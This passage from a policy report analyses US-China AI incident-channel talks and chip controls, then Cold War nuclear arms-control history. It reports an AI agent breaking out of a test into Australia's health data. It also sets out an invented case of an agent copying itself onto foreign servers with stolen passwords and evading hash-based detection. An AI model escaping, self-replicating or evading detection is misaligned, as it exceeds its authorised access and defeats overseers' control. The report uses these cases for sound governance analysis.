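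Universal membership is valuable for such tasks. The agents that reached Hugging Face and the Australian database came from an American company, and any country with computers could be affected next. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Nearly all of them had approved UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, so this can't be literally true, but few had any say in the groups that discuss frontier models. The UN also includes the United States, China and Russia, and no group of allies includes all three.

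UN membership does not make states cooperate. The United States is a member but voted against the panel, and no General Assembly procedure could oblige it to admit inspectors. An agreed definition of an AI incident is a more realistic goal for the 2027 Dialogue. Bengio asked the Security Council for one, Altman wanted a system for classifying incidents, and the OECD already has a text that could serve as a draft. Agreeing on a definition would not require countries to disclose anything about their laboratories. Washington might accept one even while it rejects oversight, because it has already made a narrow deal on AI incidents with Beijing.

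## The United States and China: an incident channel alongside chip controls

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. It was their first agreement on anything meant for use in an AI emergency. Their officials had first met to talk about AI more than two years earlier.

### From Geneva to Beijing

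The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, since neither government was known to be planning otherwise. But the Asia Society called it the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI when it offered advice for the next round of talks.

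The Geneva talks lapsed when President Trump returned to office. The Asia Society mainly blames how the channel was staffed. Someone who urged the incoming officials to continue the talks found those officials "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested, according to a Los Angeles Times report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

Their interest revived in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model highly skilled at hacking. Officials quietly explored an emergency channel for AI before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Lizzi Lee wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials had at first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for denying them access. Then they began to worry that American companies could build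 powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving its telecom networks exposed. In terms of the two-state game, both governments had raised their estimate of the danger at about the same time, which no declaration had achieved.

After the Beijing summit of 13–15 May, China listed a government dialogue on AI among the results but gave no date. The United States had announced nothing similar by the following week, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about shared safety standards, and his trade representative said that chip controls had not come up. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and credited the meeting with giving AI a "more pragmatic framework" in the relationship.

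### What the two governments agreed in September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of the next round. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described it as the first official meeting of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. But according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two teams discussed AI alongside their trade consultations, on the weekend before Xi's state visit.

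The presidents sounded far apart on AI when they met in Washington. Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took to mean he still opposed restrictions. Even so, each government published its version of an agreement at the end of the visit. China's is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

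| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

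"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text never uses it. In November, Xinhua's Korean-language service used "SI" when paraphrasing Trump and "AI" when paraphrasing Xi, so China seems willing to repeat the term without adopting it. The name could cause confusion, because most people use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved was not intelligent enough to qualify.

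The difference over dates is smaller. The American wording would have allowed a meeting in October. Both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, so the two governments apparently count the September talks as the first.

The Chinese document also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It does not link the memorandum to the AI channel, so an accident with a military AI system might fall under either or both. Wang Zichen, a Beijing analyst, told ABC News that such working-level mechanisms could make the relationship more durable than the presidents' personal diplomacy can (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The Geneva talks only partly support his point, since they were also held at working level and stopped as soon as the administration changed.

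### What the agreement leaves open

The governments have not said what counts as an incident, including how serious it must be and whether it must affect the other country. Bessent spoke of swift notice when one side has a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics during an internal exercise in June, about three months before the public found out. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had accessed any individual's records. China suffered no harm, but its officials would surely have wanted to know that an American model was breaking out of its tests.

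The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could cause it. A channel for incidents alone might not require a report while a model is escaping, only after it has damaged something. If the channel also covered hazards, each side might have to report dozens of failed tests a year and reveal a good deal about what its models can do.

It is also unclear who would staff the channel. Diplomats and security officials handled the Geneva talks, while the 2026 talks have gone through the US Treasury and the trade teams. This gives AI the attention of a minister who often meets his Chinese counterparts. But an emergency channel needs people on duty at night who can understand a technical report, and a trade delegation is unlikely to include them.

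The governments also have not said what should happen after an alert. The published texts do not oblige the receiving side to reply or the sending side to shut anything down. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, warned that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow also left a lot to the recipient's judgement, but both governments understood what a missile launch was.

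A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to continue the new dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI globally (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi suggested that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). The American government has shown no interest in global rules, so the warning channel is probably most of what the two governments agree on.

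### Did the November dialogue take place?

In October, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct way to send alerts (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over consequential decisions, neither of which China's public summary listed, according to EconoTimes. A week later neither government had announced a date.

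Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or any progress on the incident channel.

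Neither government seems to have published a record of a separate session in November. Officials may have met quietly alongside the summit, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. By early December, the two governments had not published a definition of an incident, a contact point or a shared testing method. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

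### Bessent's account of the military understanding

Bessent was the only source for a reported agreement on military AI in Shenzhen. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

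China has not publicly confirmed what Bessent described. In the Chinese account, Xi said AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's description but does not mention the armed forces. The longer Korean-language version adds that Trump named SI as an area for more cooperation, but it also contains no military commitment. The simplest explanation is that Xi agreed to a general principle in conversation and Bessent made it more specific. Alternatively, China may have accepted the point privately but not wanted to put it in writing.

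If Beijing confirmed the understanding, it would greatly extend the Lima statement, from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. But Bessent gave two versions of it in one interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and in the second, only major actions need a human. An air defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first version but might comply with the second. The second version also doesn't cover what happens after the launch, so a general could approve an attack by a thousand drones and let software choose every target.

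Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Verification would be very hard, because a drone acting with a person's authorisation looks the same from outside as one acting without it. An inspector would need to see command software and records of orders, which an army would be very reluctant to show a rival. For now, the agreement can do little more than give officers on each side a reason to object if someone proposes removing human control.

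### Chip controls, distillation and the American lead

The United States tightened its restrictions on China's AI industry during these talks. On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

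American controls had kept the best chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to chips abroad.

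A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 16 November whether an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the summit. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting, according to China News Service.

Bessent defended the restrictions in the interview where he described the military understanding, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The best American chip that China may buy is the H200, a second-tier Nvidia product, and Chinese companies have ordered few. Lee explains that security officials in Beijing have held up purchases because they fear depending on American technology. China's shortage of computing power is therefore partly its own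 choice, though the rule on rented chips takes away an option its companies had been using.

### Do the two tracks interfere?

Bessent says a rule that humans must approve military operations has "nothing to do with competition". The events of November give him some support. China went ahead with the summit on the day the chip rule took effect, and Xi called there for more cooperation on AI safety. The Lima statement also came while American chip controls were strict. Governments can evidently hold friendly meetings about AI risk while trying to hold back each other's industries.

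The United States and China may find it much harder to share anything useful. Washington is trying to stop Chinese companies from learning from American models, but some of the testing methods that Bessent wanted to discuss could help those companies improve their own. Bucknall and colleagues saw the same risk in joint testing. Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, suggested that the United States consider letting China use advanced models to find and repair weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure. This would make accidents and attacks less harmful, but it would also give a rival some of the most valuable American technology. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he thought distrust could cause even these to fail.

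Competition also affects how each side hears the other's warnings. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American request for talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, and expected more controls to follow. More controls did follow, so if an American official now tells Beijing that a certain kind of training is dangerous, Chinese officials have good reason to wonder whether the advice would slow only China down.

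Supporters of the controls can answer that widening the American lead could make everyone safer, because in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader who is far ahead can be more careful. The argument is sound if American companies use their lead to work on safety. They have sometimes delayed models to do so, but CSIS measures the lead in months, which leaves little time for that work. In the model, the danger also grows with enmity between the competitors, and the controls probably increase that enmity.

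Having Bessent in charge of so much of this is both a help and a risk. He knows what the trade negotiators are offering and can keep the AI dialogue from conflicting with it. But he could also offer a looser chip rule in return for better incident reports, or suspend the AI dialogue during a quarrel over tariffs. The incident channel would be more dependable if it stayed open whatever happened in the trade talks.

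### An invented case: a Chinese model on foreign servers

Suppose a Chinese company tests an AI agent in a data centre it rents in Southeast Asia. The engineers notice that the agent has copied itself to servers in Germany, Brazil and the United States, using stolen passwords and a software flaw that nobody had reported. The agent has not damaged anything yet.

The company first has to tell its own government, but it may hope to deal with the problem quietly instead. Officials in Beijing then have to decide whether this counts as an incident, since no one has been harmed. If they call Washington, they need to know whom to call, and the person who answers has to pass technical details to American cloud companies within hours. Germany and Brazil are not on the channel, so either Beijing or Washington also has to warn them.

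| | What it would need to reveal | What it would want to hide |
|---|---|---|
| China | That copies are loose, since when, and that this was an accident | How long the company or the government waited |
| | How to recognise the copies, and how they break in | The model itself, its full abilities, and other software flaws that Chinese spies may be using |
| | Where the escape began | Which chips the company was renting, and any sign of distillation |
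| United States | Where it has found copies and what they were doing | How it monitors foreign networks |
| | What it plans to do about them, especially outside its own territory | Its own hacking tools, and which American systems are vulnerable |
| | Whether it has deleted every copy | Any copy it has kept to study |

Recognising the copies is hard. China could send a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that reveals nothing about how the model works, and American companies could search their servers for files with the same code. But changing even one bit of a file produces a different hash, so an agent that compressed itself to fit on smaller machines would escape the search. To find it, the Americans would need to know how the agent behaves, such as which addresses it contacts and what it does when someone interferes with it. This information is more useful than a hash but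 reveals more about the model.

China would reasonably fear that the United States might keep a copy. American engineers could run the captured model, measure its abilities and look for evidence of distillation. China already complains about unfair restrictions, and reporting an accident could mean handing its rival a leading Chinese model. The United States would have similar worries if an American model turned up on Chinese servers.

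If China explained where the escape began, it would also tell the Commerce Department which foreign data centre supplied a Chinese laboratory with advanced chips. Under the chip rule, the data centre's owner could lose its licence, or be punished if it never had one. The owner would therefore have a strong reason to leave out the location, though American investigators might need it to find the remaining copies.

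Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting the accident would do China 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, while staying silent would do 5 if the United States found out anyway. If the chance of discovery is *d*, silence does 5*d* units of harm on average, so China does better to report whenever *d* is above 0.4. If each report also led to new chip restrictions that did another 2 units of harm, the total harm from reporting would be 4, and China would do better to report only when *d* was above 0.8. If the restrictions did more than 3 units of harm, China would always do better to stay silent. The calculation leaves out the help that China might get in stopping its own model, which could be considerable if copies were also spreading at home.

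The United States could make reporting less risky for China by promising not to use information from an alert to enforce its chip controls. The Commerce Department might well object, since a company could then protect itself by reporting a suspicious accident before investigators arrived. A narrower promise could cover only facts the United States did not already have. China would have to trust that promise, but the United States would have reason to keep it, because breaking it once would probably end the reports.

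If the United States finds the copies first, it would be asking China about a Chinese model, whereas Bessent described a channel for each side to report trouble with its own models. Beijing may not know about the escape because the company has not reported it. It may also suspect that Washington wants an excuse for more sanctions. American officials would have to decide whether they were seeing an accident or a cyberattack. If they tried to shut the agent down by breaking into the data centre where the escape began, China might see that as an attack.

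A government that had launched an attack could call and claim it was an accident, so a call from Beijing would not be enough to tell the two apart. But a state that wanted its attack to succeed would be reluctant to explain how to find and delete the copies, so full and accurate instructions would be fairly good evidence of good faith. They would not be proof, since an attacker could reveal some copies to protect the rest.

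## American and Soviet nuclear agreements, 1946–1972

Ten months after dropping two atomic bombs on Japan, the United States offered to give up its atomic weapons. The offer failed, and the international nuclear agency created eleven years later was much weaker than the one the Americans had proposed.

The UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. US Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee to prepare the American position. Most of the ideas came from five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, contributed the most. The consultants published their plan in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

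### International ownership of the dangerous work

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. According to the text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on Atomic Archive, they decided that inspection could not be the main protection while nations kept their own nuclear plants. Making reactor fuel and making a bomb begin with the same steps, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. A ban would itself tempt rivals to cheat as long as they ran such plants.

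The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Nations could still do other research and, under licence from the Authority, run reactors it considered safe.

This would make inspection much easier. An inspector who found a nationally run plant for bomb material wouldn't need to ask what it was for, because any such plant would be illegal. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country could gain much by seizing the ones on its own soil. The consultants thought a country that did so would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat, giving the others time to respond. They also wanted the Authority to do advanced research, partly so that its inspectors would know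 as much as the people they were checking.

### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan at the UN. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties, to be agreed in advance, for having a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the Authority's plants, obstructing its work or running dangerous projects without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council would have been able to use its veto to protect a violator.

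*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed sanctions. They saw their plan as a warning system and thought absolute security was impossible. Baruch's position on the veto also reversed American policy. When governments were drafting the UN Charter a year earlier, American officials had insisted on a veto because they did not want the Security Council to send American troops to war without their consent.

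Baruch worried that a long debate in the Security Council could delay a response until it was too late. He thought that a country which seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Penalties in the two-state game could also come too late. But removing the veto would have helped little, because punishing a great power would still have meant going to war with it.

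### Which side would go first

Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a control system was working. The consultants had not wanted to write about stages because they thought it would signal distrust, but Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, a committee member and Truman's science adviser, pointed out that the American army was shrinking fast while the Soviet Union kept its large one, so the Soviet Union would be militarily stronger if the United States gave up its bombs at once.

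*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) reassured American readers that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. The Authority's first job would be to survey and control raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists near the start, while the Americans kept their bombs until near the end. American negotiators never said exactly when the United States would give up its bombs. Truman told Baruch in July that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure nobody else could arm against them.

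Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. All countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons. They would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six months, according to a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes control of uranium, then of dangerous plants | States ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks |
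| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | Committees work out how to check compliance |
| Punishment | By the Security Council, without a veto | By national courts and by the Security Council, with a veto |
| If it failed halfway | The United States would have bombs and know more about Soviet uranium | The United States would have no bombs, and nobody could check Soviet laboratories |

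Each government's plan required the other to take the larger risk first, so both could have sincerely wanted a world without atomic bombs and still rejected each other's plans.

Gromyko also objected that international ownership would interfere in a country's internal affairs and that inspection was incompatible with sovereignty. Wu suggests a more practical reason, which is that foreign inspectors might have learned where the Soviet Union was strong and weak. Coe and Vaynman later put this difficulty at the centre of their theory. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people after the German invasion of 1941, so its leaders had some reason to worry about showing foreigners where it was vulnerable.

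### Could any version have passed?

At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

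Some historians think the United States missed chances for an agreement. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, argued that Baruch's attack on the veto let the Soviet Union reject the plan for the wrong reason, without discussing its technical merits. In 1947 Soviet negotiators suggested that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote, but the Americans did not explore the idea. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness, but Baruch had already resigned, so the fault was at least partly his successors'. Joseph Lieberman, another historian, suggested that the Soviet Union might have accepted inspectors if the United States had recognised its sphere of influence in Eastern Europe.

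Soviet documents released since then make it hard to believe that any of these chances for agreement was real. Stalin's cables show some flexibility. On 9 November 1946 he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. A Soviet scientist had warned Molotov that the country appeared to oppose all verification. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* considers these concessions alongside the crash programme to build a bomb that Stalin had begun in August 1945. The concessions were probably meant to deny the Americans a political advantage. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either.

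A better American offer would have set a date for destroying the bombs and kept the Security Council veto. It might have exposed Stalin's position more clearly but probably would not have changed it. Truman would also have had trouble getting the offer through Congress.

The Americans may have bargained harder because many of them overestimated their lead. The Acheson–Lilienthal report predicted that the situation would change profoundly in five to twenty years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush and James Conant, another committee member, had earlier put the lead at three or four years, which proved correct.

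### Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA

By the end of 1953 both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons and Britain had its own atomic bomb, so it was too late for a plan to prevent national arsenals. On 8 December President Eisenhower proposed a much easier plan to the UN General Assembly, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace". Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, which would store it safely and supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. He said one advantage was that this work could begin before countries had agreed on worldwide inspection.

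Eisenhower had another reason for proposing that both countries give up nuclear material. He wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position, so an offer that looked generous would also have served American interests.

Soviet leaders first replied that a ban on using nuclear weapons should come before any such agency. Molotov also warned the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that spreading reactors would spread the material for bombs. His concern was reasonable, and the agency later spent much of its time on this problem. The United States went ahead with its allies, and the Soviet Union joined the negotiations once it was clear they would continue without it. Governments approved the agency's statute in October 1956, and the IAEA was established in July 1957.

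The Authority proposed in 1946 would have taken dangerous technology away from nations, whereas the IAEA promised to help them get it, on condition that they did not use it for weapons. This offer made the agency attractive to countries that would never have joined a body that only policed them.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich describes Atoms for Peace as partly a claim to leadership. Eisenhower wanted to limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable, turn public attention away from bombs and shape the postwar order. Countries that learned on American reactors would need American fuel and training, which gave the United States influence over their programmes.

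The United States kept much of that influence for itself by supplying countries directly instead of going through the IAEA. According to an official history of the agency, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?*, Washington did this because the agency had no effective safeguards yet and because direct deals let it choose its partners. In 1958 the United States, the agency's main sponsor, also accepted the safeguards of Euratom, the western European nuclear body, in place of the IAEA's. The history calls this the most serious setback of those years.

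The same history says the IAEA was "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for almost forty years. This is accurate but a little harsh, since governments had never given the agency any power over American or Soviet weapons. Röhrlich makes the fairer point that governments built the instruments they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones.

### What the Cuban crisis changed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. Soviet diplomats in Washington gave their coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles, he had the message read on Moscow radio because that was faster.

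American officials proposed a direct link between Washington and Moscow in spring 1962, as part of a much larger disarmament plan. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the two governments took up the link separately and signed an agreement in June 1963. The hotline was a teleprinter, since a written message gave each leader time to think and reduced the risk of translation errors. It began working on 30 August.

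Neither government had to use the hotline, and installing it revealed nothing about either side's weapons. It was first seriously tested during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake, President Johnson used the line to explain to Moscow why American aircraft were suddenly flying towards the fighting. The hotline allowed one side to give an innocent explanation before the other reacted, although it could not prevent either from lying.

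That same summer, the two governments signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests. Both had wanted to ban all tests, but they could not agree on how many inspections a year to allow on each other's territory. The Soviet Union offered two or three and the United States asked for seven. They solved the problem by leaving underground tests out. Each side could detect most tests in the air, in space and under water with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Because the treaty allowed underground tests, both sides continued them for decades.

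### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and by then engineers in West Germany, Sweden, India and Japan could probably have built one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was drafted in response, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

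The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promise not to acquire them, and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they get a right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member, including the five, promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

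The promises in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty are not equally strong. A non-nuclear state that diverts uranium to weapons breaks a specific rule, and inspectors may catch it. The promise to disarm has no deadline, and nobody checks whether it is kept. India refused to join, mainly because it considered the treaty discriminatory. France and China stayed out until 1992, although the treaty let them keep their weapons.

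The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty for overlapping reasons. Both feared that more nuclear powers would mean more accidents, and that a small ally's war could drag in its protector. Each also worried about particular countries, and the Soviet Union wanted above all to keep the bomb from West Germany. The United States had been planning a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, with multinational crews that would have included West Germans, and the Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed it. Once the United States dropped the plan, the two governments could submit identical drafts in August 1967, even though the United States was then bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

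The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the NPT partly because other countries made most of the concessions. The treaty did not reduce the two powers' arsenals or give inspectors the right to enter their weapons plants. Because neither power had to disarm before the other, the treaty also avoided the question that had ruined the Baruch Plan.

West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would steal their commercial secrets, while their American and Soviet competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967, Johnson tried to reassure them by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA as well. Inspectors would have had little to find there, because the United States already had the bomb, but the offer made the burden look fairer.

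### Rules for ships that got too close

American and Soviet warships followed each other around the world in the 1960s. They cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other, while aircraft flew low over ships. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. The following May, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying close to an American aircraft carrier, killing its crew. The United States had proposed talks on safety at sea a few weeks before the crash, but the Soviet government did not agree until 1970.

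The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of one another and to signal what they were about to do. They could not simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, so captains had to use their judgement. The agreement did not limit the number of ships, and both navies could still shadow each other.

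Naval officers ran the arrangement and met every year to review complaints. Either country could respond to a violation only by complaining or by behaving similarly in return. That was probably enough, because a captain had little to gain from a collision that might drown his own crew. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the two countries had well over a hundred ships close together in the Mediterranean, and none of them collided seriously or opened fire.

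### Frights first, inspectors last

Most of the successful agreements followed an alarming event. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty after China's first nuclear test, and agreed on naval rules after collisions between their ships. But the destruction of Hiroshima had been a greater shock than any of these, and it led only to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed. The agreements made after 1962 also required much less of governments than that plan had.

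The superpowers did not inspect each other's nuclear forces under any of the agreements described here. They relied on satellites to check the missile limits they signed in May 1972. Americans first inspected Soviet missile bases in 1988, under a treaty on medium-range missiles, 42 years after Baruch's speech. The IAEA had sent inspectors abroad much earlier, but to other countries. The rivals did accept inspection in Antarctica, where little was at stake. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 let each side visit the other's research stations in a region where neither had weapons.

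The small agreements may have built some of the trust that later inspections needed, but the balance of power had also changed. One explanation Wu mentions for the late start of the missile talks is that Soviet leaders were unwilling to bargain until they had caught up with the United States. If this is right, a hotline cannot by itself lead rivals to inspections.

### Sharing locks with a rival

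The United States also helped make Soviet weapons safer by sharing the idea of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised detonation. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech that he hoped Soviet officials would notice.

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) compares this with three later cases in which American officials considered sharing such technology.

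| Country | What the United States did | Contacts between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Shared the basic idea of the locks | Few, but the idea was simple |
| Russia, 1990s | Shared more advanced ways to protect warheads | Close, between weapons laboratories |
| China, 1990s | Refused to share the locks | Recent and limited |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Gave training and equipment, but not the locks | Limited, with strong suspicion on both sides |

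Ding argues that a common interest in preventing accidents was not enough for states to share nuclear safety technology, and that sharing also depended heavily on how complicated the technology was. A government can explain a simple idea in a speech. An advanced lock has to fit a particular warhead, so experts from the two countries must work together and may reveal how their weapons are built, which requires them to trust each other before they start. American and Soviet scientists had measured each other's nuclear tests together in 1988, and this helped when Russia needed assistance after the Soviet Union collapsed. Pakistani officials, by contrast, feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

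The argument is persuasive, but four cases are too few to prove it. Russia in the 1990s was poor and on good terms with Washington, so politics could explain both the friendly relations between scientists and the sharing. The United States also did the sharing in all four cases, and another country might have weighed the risks differently.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same history. It suggests that the United States may want to make Chinese AI safer to protect itself, and that contacts between experts now could make cooperation possible later. Like Bucknall and colleagues, it warns that technical help could also improve a rival's AI. It treats incident reporting and procedures for managing risk as safer subjects for cooperation.

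American and Chinese nuclear experts have a long history of contact. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China was a latecomer and eager to learn when cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, their rivalry has since ended official cooperation on nuclear security, but experts from both countries met at the centre again in July 2026.

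## How IAEA inspectors work, and where they have failed

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all their nuclear material. The agreement is meant to let inspectors find out quickly if a government diverts material to a bomb. Inspectors check the government's records of its material, monitor its plants and report signs of diversion. They have no power to stop a diversion, so other governments decide how to respond.

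### What a state declares, and how inspectors check it

A government first lists all its nuclear material and where it is kept, then reports changes, usually every month. Plant operators record whatever enters or leaves each defined area of a plant, and the government sends the figures to the agency.

The government must also hand over design information, which describes a plant's layout and how material flows through it. Inspectors walk through the building and check it against the drawings, looking for differences such as a pipe that isn't on the plan. The original rule let a government send this information as late as 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under a stricter rule from 1992, known as modified Code 3.1, it must send the first design information as soon as it decides to build. Iran stopped applying this rule in February 2021. It is the only country with significant nuclear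 activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not apply the rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

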